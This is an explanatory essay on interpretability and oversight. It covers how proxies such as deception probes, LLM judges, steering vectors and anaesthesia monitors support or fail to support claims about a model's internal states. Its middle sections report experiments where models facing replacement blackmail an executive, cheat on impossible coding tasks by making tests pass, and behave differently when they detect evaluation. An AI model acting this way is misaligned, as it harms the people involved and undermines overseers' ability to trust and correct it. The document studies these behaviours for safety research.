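Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem with brain scans. A region that is active when people process language may also be active during other mental processes, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is processing language. It can still be evidence. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) calls inferring a mental process from brain activity "reverse inference" and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how much evidence it provides.

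The example was Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain that neuroscientists have traditionally associated with language. Poldrack searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons, for activity in a 20 mm cube in this region:

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5%). These percentages correspond to the TPR and FPR of a detector, and their ratio is about 2.3. If the probability of language processing was 0.50 before the scan, activity in the region raises it to 0.69. By a convention that Poldrack cites, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

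The region's selectivity, meaning how much more often it responds to the process of interest than to everything else, limits the inference. (Hewitt and Liang use the same word for a different quantity, which they calculate with random labels.) Poldrack wrote in a later article that when many different processes activate a region, activity there adds little evidence for any one of them. Smaller regions were more selective, with a ratio of 4.5 for a 4 mm cube and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube.

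The estimate depends on which experiments researchers chose to run and enter in the database. It also relies on broad categories, so a comparison could count as "not language" even if the participants were silently naming what they saw. A deception probe's false positive rate similarly depends on which honest examples someone chose to include. By the convention above, the detector's ratio of 95 is very strong evidence, but it applies only to honest transcripts like those in its test set.

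Gupta and colleagues' stress tests show how low the ratio can fall. Their probes flagged at least 87% of honest sarcastic responses. Even if they also flagged every sarcastic lie, the ratio would be at most 1/0.87, or about 1.15. A flag on a sarcastic response is therefore almost no evidence of deception.

Poldrack suggests strengthening a reverse inference by using a more selective measurement or by starting from a higher prior probability, for example by adding evidence from behaviour. In a study of moral dilemmas that Poldrack discusses, researchers inferred from activity in several brain regions that some dilemmas engaged people's emotions. Participants also took longer to approve of harmful actions in those dilemmas, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of emotional conflict. An overseer could similarly give more weight to a high deception score if the model had a reason to lie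 and its tool records contradicted its answer.

### Smooth improvement that looks like a jump

A cut-off can also create the appearance of a sudden change. Suppose that an AI agent has to complete 20 steps in a row, that its chance of success is the same at each step, and that one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing is the accuracy per step raised to the power of 20:

| Accuracy per step | Success on all 20 steps |
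|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

The first column shows steady improvement in an ability the agent already had. Someone who saw only the second column might think that the agent had acquired a new ability between the second and fourth rows.

This was the central issue in a dispute about "emergent abilities" in language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed close to zero as models grew and then rose steeply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Exact-match scoring gives no credit unless every digit is right, which makes a long sum similar to the 20-step task. When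 Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead, GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores improved smoothly with size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them with a harsh metric.

Wei replied that exact match is sometimes the right metric, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 has little use for 37. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even when the researchers used continuous metrics.

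The two sides were partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden jump in a score need not reflect a sudden change in the model's abilities. But an agent that finishes 82% of its tasks is far more useful, and potentially far more dangerous, than one that finishes 12%, even if it improved gradually. An overseer should therefore track accuracy per step for early warning and task success to judge the consequences.

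### A misalignment rate that depends on the judge

Cut-offs applied by an automated judge can distort a result even when nothing about the model changes. Gupta and colleagues demonstrated this for emergent misalignment, an effect in which further training on narrow material, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with emergent abilities.)

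Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 harmless exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and similar subjects. They collected 150 responses from the trained model to each of eight open-ended questions. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. Following earlier studies, the researchers counted a response as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

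The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses under different judges and scoring methods. The responses are the same throughout.

| Judge | How the score is calculated | Boundary scores count as misaligned | Boundary scores do not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Single score | 9.62% | 3.72% |
| GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| GPT-5 mini | Single score | 12.87% | 8.02% |

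The rate ranges from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which judge the researchers used and whether they set the threshold at "below 30" or "30 or below". The choice between "below 30" and "30 or below" matters so much because judges tend to give round numbers. For another model, which other researchers had trained on a legal dataset, about 15% of the responses scored exactly 30, so including them raised the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%.

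The weighted average weights each score by the probability the judge assigns to it. If the judge gives a 60% probability to 30 and a 40% probability to 40, the single score is 30 but the weighted average is 34. Averages rarely land exactly on the cut-off, so it rarely matters whether a score of exactly 30 counts as above or below it. The method could not be used with GPT-5 mini, because OpenAI did not make the necessary probabilities available. It also doesn't settle whether 30 was a sensible cut-off.

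Gupta and colleagues recommend treating these rates as relative, not absolute, and their results give this some support. They also trained the model on 200 harmless exchanges with scatological themes, and this version had a lower misalignment rate than the first under every judge and scoring rule. But the size of the difference varied. The first version's rate was 1.2 times the second's under one rule and 1.8 times under another.

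The absolute rates are also hard to interpret because, when misalignment is rare, a judge's false alarms can make up much of the total, as they did with the million transcripts. The judge's instructions may have encouraged false alarms, since they began by describing the model as possibly "harmful for humans". It is therefore sensible to compare against a model trained on harmless data. With weighted scores, the researchers obtained rates of 5.88% and 4.52%, similar to the 4.01% that another group had reported after training on deliberately misaligned code. A rate of about 4% would therefore not by itself show that the harmful content of the training data was responsible.

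### Evidence for a real threshold

To find out whether a system has a threshold of its own, researchers need to look at the scores before anyone applies a cut-off. Suppose that a model's rate of harmful actions is 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% at scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, with equal numbers of cases at each score. A cut-off at 35 gives a low group with an average rate of 20% and a high group with an average of 45%. Reporting only these averages could easily suggest that the model changes at 35, although a cut-off between any other two neighbouring scores would give the same 25-point gap. If the five rates were instead 2%, 3%, 4%, 60% and 62%, there would be good reason to suspect a real change between 30 and 40.

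A real change should also appear in the same place when researchers use a different metric, new prompts or a second training run. It should become clearer as they collect more cases near the suspected threshold. The jump in the 20-step example would fail this test because it disappears when we measure accuracy per step.

Averages can hide thresholds as well as create them. If ten models each switched abruptly from never misbehaving to always misbehaving, at scores spread evenly from 5 to 95, their average rate of misbehaviour would rise in small, regular steps. Researchers would have to examine each model separately to see the abrupt changes, and no single cut-off would suit all ten.

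The strongest evidence on whether a threshold exists in the system would come from changing the underlying state by equal amounts from different starting points. If there is a threshold, a change that crosses it should have a large effect on behaviour, while a change of the same size that stays on one side should have little. If behaviour changes about equally each time, the cut-off may still be convenient, but it is the overseer's choice.

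### How anaesthetists score unconsciousness

Anaesthetists have tested a proxy with a cut-off more thoroughly than anyone has tested a deception probe. They cannot directly observe whether a patient is conscious during surgery, and a muscle relaxant may stop the patient from moving or speaking. Many therefore use the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from electrodes on the forehead. A fully awake person should score close to 100, and 0 means the monitor detects no electrical activity in the brain.

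Schuller and Ly (2025), in *Counting the waves*, explain how the monitor produces this number, based largely on another researcher's reverse-engineering of the algorithm. The monitor divides the electrical signal into segments of about two seconds, discards those with obvious interference, and calculates how much power the signal has at each frequency. It then combines three ratios:

- **Beta ratio:** log(power at 30–47 Hz / power at 11–20 Hz)
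- **Normalised gamma:** log(power at 40–47 Hz / power at 0.5–47 Hz)
- **Delta ratio:** log(power at 0.5–4 Hz / power at 11–20 Hz)

Common anaesthetics such as propofol and sevoflurane reduce the power at high frequencies and increase it at low ones. The first two ratios therefore fall, and the third determines how much weight each of them gets. The monitor rescales the result to resemble a score out of 100. Under very deep anaesthesia, the brain's activity comes in bursts separated by periods of near silence. If these silences take up more than half of the last 63 seconds, the monitor ignores the ratios and uses a different formula:

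BIS = 50 − (percentage of time silent / 2)

A patient whose signal is silent 80% of the time scores 10. The full algorithm has more than ten ratios and several other rules. The developers chose the combination that best matched the responsiveness of the people they tested, rather than deriving it from a theory of consciousness.

The usual target during surgery is a score of 40 to 60, and MPOG's *EEG/BIS Monitoring Tips*, a guide for anaesthetists, lists these as the default alarm limits. Schuller and Ly argue that the evidence is against treating this range as a guarantee of unconsciousness. In the original calibration study, about 15% of participants on low doses still responded to a voice at scores between 50 and 60. Each person may well lose responsiveness abruptly, but the score at which this happens varies. Some participants did not respond at 75, while others still did at 51.

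The base rate creates a further difficulty. *Reduction in the incidence of awareness using BIS monitoring* reports that two patients in a monitored group, or 0.04%, later remembered being awake. It also found that 19% of the group had scored above 60 for at least four minutes while going under. Both aware patients were among them, so the alarm caught every known case, but only about one in 500 patients with such an episode had been aware.

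### Awake volunteers with low scores

Much of the signal above 30 Hz comes from forehead muscles rather than the brain. Schuller and Ly put the share at more than 90% in people who are awake. Anaesthetics relax these muscles and also cause unconsciousness, so they are a common cause of the low score and the unconsciousness. The correlation should therefore fail if something relaxes the muscles but leaves the person awake.

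Muscle relaxants can lower the score of someone who is awake. In 2015, Schuller and colleagues gave two of these drugs, suxamethonium and rocuronium, to ten fully awake volunteers, who could still communicate because the researchers kept the drugs out of one forearm. Scores fell on both versions of the monitor they tested, to as low as 44 on one and 47 on the other. Some volunteers scored below 60 for several minutes, and the scores did not recover until movement returned.

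These scores were the extremes, and *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports medians of 66 with suxamethonium and 73 with rocuronium, so the score would usually have stayed above the alarm limit of 60. The volunteers' brain signals looked the same as before, except that they no longer contained traces of muscle activity and eye movement. The experiment shows that the score depends partly on muscle activity, which undermines the measurement claim for paralysed patients. But the volunteers had received no anaesthetic, so the experiment does not show how often the monitor misses awareness in surgery.

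Other monitors have the same weakness. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, replayed recordings from awake, paralysed volunteers through the Conox monitor. Its consciousness score fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials, and 42% of its readings during paralysis were below 60. *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* found that a third monitor also needed muscle activity to give correct readings and did not always give the same result for the same recording. Agreement between these monitors would therefore be weak evidence that a paralysed patient was unconscious.

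### Three trials of the monitor

A monitor can depend on the wrong signal and still help patients. Three randomised trials tested whether anaesthetists' use of BIS made patients less likely to be aware during surgery. All three enrolled patients at high risk of awareness and interviewed them afterwards.

The B-Aware trial (Myles, Leslie and colleagues, *Bispectral index monitoring to prevent awareness during anaesthesia*, 2004) compared BIS-guided anaesthesia with routine care. The B-Unaware trial (*Anesthesia awareness and the bispectral index*, 2008) compared BIS-guided anaesthesia with a protocol based on the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath. The BAG-RECALL trial (Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues, *Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population*, 2011) made the same comparison as B-Unaware in a larger group, with audible alarms for both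 protocols. The table shows the number of patients with confirmed or definite awareness.

| Trial | Alternative to BIS | Aware with BIS | Aware with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware | Routine care | 2 of 1,225 | 11 of 1,238 |
| B-Unaware | Gas protocol | 2 of 967 | 2 of 974 |
| BAG-RECALL | Gas protocol | 7 of 2,861 | 2 of 2,852 |

B-Aware is evidence that BIS-guided care prevented awareness. This care reduced the risk by 82%, but there were so few cases that the 95% confidence interval ran from 17% to 98%. The result is more striking because Myles and colleagues enrolled only patients who were to receive muscle relaxants, the drugs that lowered the volunteers' scores. But the trial compared two ways of caring for patients, which differed in more than the number on the monitor. The anaesthetists may have responded to real signs of waking, or having a target may have made them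 more attentive to the dose. The trial also did not compare cut-offs, so it provides no evidence that 60 is better than 50. According to Schuller and Ly, one B-Aware patient was fully aware although the score never rose above 55, and the researchers suggested that 55 might be a safer limit.

B-Unaware found no difference, but with two cases in each group it could not have detected even a halving of the risk. *Anesthesia awareness and the bispectral index* also reports that only one of the four aware patients had a score above 60. BAG-RECALL had more patients, and the BIS group did worse, with seven definite cases to the gas group's two. Chance could explain that gap, since the confidence interval for the difference included zero. When Avidan and colleagues added possible cases, the count was 19 to 8, and the interval no longer included zero.

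Citeline's *Anesthesia awareness* reported at the time that the monitor manufacturer's medical director objected to B-Unaware's use of the gas protocol, rather than standard care, for comparison. This fairly describes the difference between the trials, and *Making brain monitoring routine*, which argues for wider use of brain monitoring, makes a similar point. The results are compatible if either protocol is better than routine care. But the objection doesn't support the idea that BIS has a special advantage because it monitors the brain. The gas concentration is also a proxy, which measures the dose without trying to detect consciousness, and it did at least as well in these trials. One possible reason is delay. WashU's *Device no better than cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness* notes that the BIS reading can take up to a minute to respond when a patient begins to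 wake.

The two later trials leave out patients who receive all their anaesthetic drugs through a vein. These patients have no anaesthetic gas in their breath to measure, so BIS may be one of the few warnings available. The patients in these trials were also at higher risk of awareness than most people who have surgery. *Prevention of Intraoperative Awareness with Explicit Recall in an Unselected Surgical Population* (Mashour, Shanks and colleagues, 2012) reports an overall awareness rate of about 0.15%, compared with 0.89% in B-Aware's routine-care group. If BIS reduced the risk by the same proportion in both populations, anaesthetists would have to monitor several times as many ordinary patients to prevent one case.

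Schuller and Ly distinguish two ways of using the monitor. An anaesthetist can give a standard dose with a safety margin and treat an unexpected score as a reason to check the equipment and the patient. An alarm that works only some of the time is still useful here, because the patient's safety doesn't depend on it. The anaesthetist can instead reduce the dose until the score approaches 60. This moves patients from a range where nearly everyone is unconscious to one where some of the original volunteers were still responding, so the cut-off has to be right for each patient. Schuller and Ly consider this second use unsafe if the anaesthetist relies on the score alone.

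## Testing by intervention whether a measured state drives behaviour

Schuller and colleagues tested for a confounder by giving muscle relaxants to awake volunteers. The drugs changed muscle activity without affecting consciousness, and the monitor's score fell. Researchers can test the measurement claim more directly by changing the target state and checking whether the score changes too. They can test the explanatory claim more directly by changing the model's internal representation of the state and checking whether its behaviour changes.

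### Changing the state and watching the score

Researchers can't directly switch an intention to deceive on and off, so they usually change a model's input in a way that should alter the state and very little else. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Emotion vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as "afraid" and "calm". The researchers wrote a message in which a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams.

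As the dose stated in the message rose from safe to life-threatening, the score for "afraid" rose and the score for "calm" fell. In a similar message, doses of 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg produced no clear difference in the early layers. In later layers, which combine the number with the rest of the message, the "terrified" score was higher for the larger dose.

The wording barely changed, so vocabulary cannot explain this result. But the danger described in the message changed along with any reaction the model had to it, so the scores may depend on the danger rather than on a state of the model. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including a fictional character's, and do not by themselves track a lasting emotional state.

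Researchers get more control by changing a model's activations directly. They use this method to test introspective reports, in which a model describes its own internal state. An overseer might want to use such a report as a proxy for that state. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed four criteria for these reports: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. Grounding, which is the measurement claim applied to self-reports, requires the report to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report.

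In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect changes to its own activations. Each prompt listed ten labelled tokens. In some runs, the researchers added a concept vector to the activations at one of these tokens, and in others they changed nothing. The text was identical in both cases, and the model had to name the altered token or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own earlier output as a clue.

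Averaged over six sets of labels, the three models named the right token in 44–66% of altered runs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten. Accuracy fell below chance when the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the result. Accuracy also stayed low when they put the concept's name in the text without injecting anything.

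This is good evidence that one kind of report is grounded, but the reports were still unreliable. The models correctly answered "none" in only 63–89% of unaltered runs, and with one set of labels, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 13%. The vectors were also artificial, and a model that can locate one may not be able to report a state that arises naturally. Simpler tests that ask a model whether something changed can also mislead. Zou and colleagues point out that earlier research found that the injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" in general, which partly explains its "yes" answers in these tests.

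### Steering, ablation and patching step by step

To test whether a representation drives behaviour, researchers have three main tools. The most common is steering. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes a standard procedure:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Randomise which answer is A and which is B, so that the vector does not simply represent a letter.
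2. Record the activations at one layer for both answers to each question, and average the differences between them. This gives a vector v.
3. While the model processes a new prompt, replace the activations a with a + λv.
4. Repeat with a range of positive and negative values of λ, which sets the dose, and measure how the behaviour changes.

The test has to measure whether the intervention changes the model's behaviour, because adding a linear probe's weights to the activations necessarily raises the probe's score, whatever the model does.

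Ablation removes something. To ablate a direction u of length 1, researchers subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

a′ = a − (a · u)u

Researchers can ablate a whole component by setting its output to zero or to its average value. If the behaviour disappears, it may have depended on that component.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Zou and colleagues used it to study how a model comes to report an injected vector, focusing on attention heads, which move information between tokens. They ran the same prompt with and without the injection, then copied the outputs of 32 heads from the run with the injection into the run without it. This made the model more likely to claim that a token had changed. Copying the outputs of a separately chosen set of 32 heads in the other direction made the model answer "none" more often. On validation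 data, both sets had larger effects than random sets of the same size from the same layers.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a small case study posted on the LessWrong forum, shows why interventions need controls. In its scenario, the model is an AI assistant at a company and discovers that it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Gemma 3 12B attempted blackmail in 67% of runs. By the end of the model's written reasoning, a probe could predict with an AUROC of 0.74 whether it would attempt blackmail.

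Ablating the probe's direction from every layer reduced blackmail to 0%, but the outputs were all gibberish. Ablating random directions also broke the model in three out of five attempts. Steering against the probe's direction reduced blackmail only to 53–60%. With 15 to 20 runs per condition, that drop amounts to just a few runs.

A separate direction, built from 20 pairs of sentences contrasting desperation with calm, worked much better. Steering slightly toward calm reduced blackmail from 67% to 13% with every output still coherent, and steering slightly toward desperation raised it to 80%. Even with so few runs, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise could easily be. At twice the strength, steering toward calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of the outputs coherent, whereas four random directions of the same size left none coherent. The experiment did not test random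 directions at the lower strength, where steering toward calm reduced blackmail without any loss of coherence.

Steering with random directions is only a minimum control. A network may respond strongly to any direction it has learned to use, so researchers should also steer with directions for unrelated concepts. If a direction combines several ideas, researchers can split it into parts. For example, *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* split an "automated grader" direction into a part that contrasts machines with humans and a part that contrasts correctness with quality, and steered with each.

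Researchers also need to check what else the intervention changes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) divides the change in the target behaviour by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, which penalises a vector that works by disrupting the model's predictions generally. The right steering strength may depend on the setting. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, observes that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely in single-turn chat, although developers increasingly deploy models as agents that use tools.

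### Emotion vectors that predict and control

Anthropic's research on emotion vectors is among the strongest evidence that a measured representation can drive behaviour. For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. These vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

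They then asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and summarised its choices as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The score for "blissful" while Claude read about an activity correlated with the activity's Elo score at 0.71, and the score for "hostile" correlated at −0.74. A common cause could explain these correlations, since pleasant activities might produce both high "blissful" scores and strong preferences.

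To test this, the researchers steered on the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' Elo scores by an average of 212, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time would win about 77% of comparisons after steering with "blissful" and 15% after steering with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, a vector's steering effect was strongly correlated with its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). A general disturbance would be unlikely to raise preferences with some vectors and lower them with others in line with those original correlations.

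Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports similar results for misbehaviour. In blackmail scenarios, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail 22% of the time. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. The "desperate" score also rose when the model repeatedly failed at programming tasks that had no legitimate solution. It peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Steering with "desperate" made cheating more common, sometimes without any sign of emotion in the text.

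Anthropic suggests monitoring these vectors as an early warning of misbehaviour. The steering results support the claim that the vectors help explain behaviour, but they don't establish how well such a monitor would work. The "desperate" score also rises when the model reads a desperate email from someone else, so a monitor could raise many false alarms. Stronger steering also doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

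### Three scores that failed as early warnings

Researchers at a 2026 ICML workshop reported three attempts to use internal scores as warnings before a model acts. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi examined whether scores that seemed valid by ordinary standards predicted harmful text or tool use before the model produced it.

One score used the direction that separates a fine-tuned version of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from its base version. It distinguished the two models perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but it crossed its threshold in none of 143 contexts that the researchers examined just before the assistant's turn. It also missed all 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe response that the researchers had started. If the score caught even 1% of such cases, the chance of 342 misses in a row would be about 3%. A lower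 threshold might have caught some, but the AUROC was no evidence of this, because it measured how well the score separated the two models, not how well it separated safe from unsafe actions.

Fomin and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the unsafe text they had supplied. These probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

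A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.80 by detecting only the subject area. Suppose two areas have equal numbers of cases, and a model continues unsafely in 80% of cases in one and 20% in the other. A probe that detects only the area will rank an unsafe case above a safe one 64% of the time and tie 32% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. The probes gave no improvement in five of the six combinations when trained on one area and tested on another, which is consistent with this explanation.

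Fomin and colleagues also studied emotion vectors in Gemma 3 27B, using a blackmail scenario. The scores made sense as descriptions of the text. But when two versions of the scenario were identical up to a certain point, the internal states up to that point were indistinguishable. No score could have separated them there, because these models process text from left to right, so later text can't affect earlier activations. If the version that leads to blackmail differs only in a later email, no monitor can detect the difference before that email arrives.

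The steering results count more strongly against the idea that emotion in particular drives blackmail. Emotion steering looked less specific when the researchers compared it with steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. Part of the effect may therefore come from pushing the model along any learned direction. The LessWrong experiment would not have revealed this, because it compared emotion only with random directions.

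These results do not overturn Anthropic's, which came from a different and probably much more capable model. Desperation and calm also had opposite effects on Claude, which a general disturbance would not easily explain. But the 35 vectors in the preference experiment all represented emotions, so it does not show how a vector for cats would have compared. Running the same test on Claude's blackmail rate would be more informative than testing more emotion vectors.

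### Steering evaluation awareness

Steering has also changed how models respond to signs of being tested. In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints (notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds) more often during evaluations than in deployment. They then steered it with a vector built from prompts that contrasted evaluation with deployment. The steered model behaved as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with testing.

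The researchers built the vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not simply have represented the new habit of writing type hints. They also knew what the model was supposed to do in each setting, because they had trained it to. This makes the experiment a strong test of whether the method can work, but behaviour that emerges without such training might depend on evaluation awareness in a different way.

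Heidari and colleagues built their probe's direction from the same 16 pairs of prompts. They tested whether the probe separated benchmark prompts from chats, though prompt format may have helped it do so. They also tested whether it predicted which responses would mention being tested. For the second test, they collected three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the MASK benchmark, and a language model rated each response from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (adapting its behaviour strategically). The rank correlation between the probe's score and this rating was below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer of all six models.

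The correlation would have been low even for a good predictor, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses were rated 0. If 5% of responses are rated above 0, a perfect ranking gives a rank correlation of about 0.38. The state may also have varied little, because all the prompts came from a benchmark. But in four of the six models, the direction did no better than the best of ten random directions, so there is little sign that it predicted these mentions.

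Steering with the direction nevertheless affected the ratings. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models, using doses up to the average size of the activations. In the three with clear results, pushing towards evaluation raised the average rating by up to about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points. Pushing equally hard towards deployment had smaller effects, which suggests that the size of the push doesn't fully explain the increases. The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, gave irregular results and returned empty responses at some doses. Making a model mention tests more often doesn't establish that its other behaviour in tests depends on the same direction.

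### When prediction and control come apart

A direction can therefore control a behaviour without predicting it, or the reverse. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) introduced the term "predict/control discrepancy" for this mismatch in earlier studies, where the best direction for predicting a behaviour was different from the best one for steering it. The table shows the four possible combinations.

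| Predicts behaviour | Controls behaviour | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The "blissful" vector and task preferences (Sofroniew and colleagues) | The prediction claim, and the explanatory claim if the controls hold up |
| Yes | No | The probe for the decision to blackmail (*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*) | The prediction claim only |
| No | Yes | The evaluation direction and mentions of being tested (Heidari and colleagues) | Steering as a way to change behaviour, but not monitoring |
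| No | No | A random direction at a low dose | Neither claim, at that layer and dose |

A probe can predict a behaviour without measuring anything that causes it. Suppose two activations, a₁ and a₂, are both high exactly when a model is about to lie, but only a₁ affects the later layers. A probe that reads a₂ will predict lies perfectly, but changing a₂ will not affect whether the model lies. *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, another forum post, reports a similar case in Gemma 2 2B. Steering along a direction for calm and confidence moved the model's cheating rate between 4% and 44%, but suppressing a probe that predicted cheating did not bring the rate back down.

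A state can control behaviour without predicting it if the state hardly varies in ordinary use. Pulling the handbrake would stop a car on the motorway, but nobody pulls it there, so the handbrake's position doesn't predict which cars will slow down.

A direction that predicts a behaviour can also reduce that behaviour when added to a model's activations. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) tested directions in the outputs of single attention heads for concepts such as truthfulness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and wealth-seeking. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one direction detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it steadily reduced wealth-seeking. The researchers found three such directions for each of 15 combinations of model and concept, then confirmed the pattern on separate test questions.

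A high insulin level is a good sign of high blood sugar, because insulin rises after a meal, but injecting insulin lowers blood sugar. Some attention heads might similarly respond to a concept by counteracting it, although Torop and colleagues do not establish why the inversion occurs.

The researchers found a way to recognise inverted directions without generating any text. When they steered one head, they measured whether later heads that also detected the concept moved towards it or away from it. This distinguished inverted directions from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91. In a standard method that steers many heads at once, reversing the directions that appeared to be inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 tests. This improvement suggests that inverted directions are common enough to matter, although the number found is weak evidence of how common they are, because the researchers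 had deliberately searched for them.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a reversed one, because the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found concepts that were present in a network's middle layers but not yet in a form that affected its output. For one family of concepts in Gemma 2 2B, steering had an efficiency of 0.000 at layer 13 and 1.31 at layer 24.

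They may also have used a slightly wrong direction. In the LessWrong experiment, the direction for the blackmail decision barely affected behaviour, although its cosine similarity with the desperation direction was about 0.75. The author describes the remainder as the 25% that differs, which understates it. If both vectors have length 1, the part of one perpendicular to the other has length √(1 − 0.75²), or about 0.66, which is large enough that it could matter. The author also used different layers and doses for the two directions, which could equally explain the result.

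A failed intervention therefore counts only against the claim that changing this direction, at this layer and by this amount, changes the behaviour. The measurement may still predict the behaviour.

### Overlap and causal effect in written reasoning

The difference between correlation and control also matters when testing whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its answer. One approach is to check whether the same internal features are active when the model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared measures of this overlap with the effect of removing the shared features.

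The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Suppose features 1 to 6 are active for the direct answer and features 3 to 8 are active after reasoning. Four of the eight features are shared, so the Jaccard similarity, a measure of overlap, is 4/8 = 0.5. They then ablated the shared features from the direct run. If the probability of the model's answer falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the causal effect is 0.5.

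Across five models and four sets of questions, the overlap was generally high, but its correlation with the causal effect was at best weak and sometimes negative in early layers. The researchers also divided the cases at the median of each measure. Among cases with an above-median causal effect, 53% had above-median overlap, and among those with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect. Both figures would be about 50% if the two measures were unrelated.

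The ablation passed several checks. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one of the two runs had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the overall size of the change. However, removing the most strongly active features had slightly more effect than removing the shared ones. The shared features may therefore matter because they are strongly active rather than because the reasoning also uses them.

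An overseer who relied on overlap would learn very little about whether those features produced the answer. Even if the features had a large causal effect, the written explanation would still be incomplete, because Wang and colleagues found that some important shared features never appeared in the text.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Even a successful ablation may not identify the main cause. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed that much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to do better on later parts, comes from induction heads. These are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to what followed the first "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" more likely.

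Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed during a short period of training, and that in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. They also intervened on small models. When they changed the models' design so that induction heads could form earlier, the improvement came earlier, and ablating the heads reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that most of their evidence for large models was correlational.

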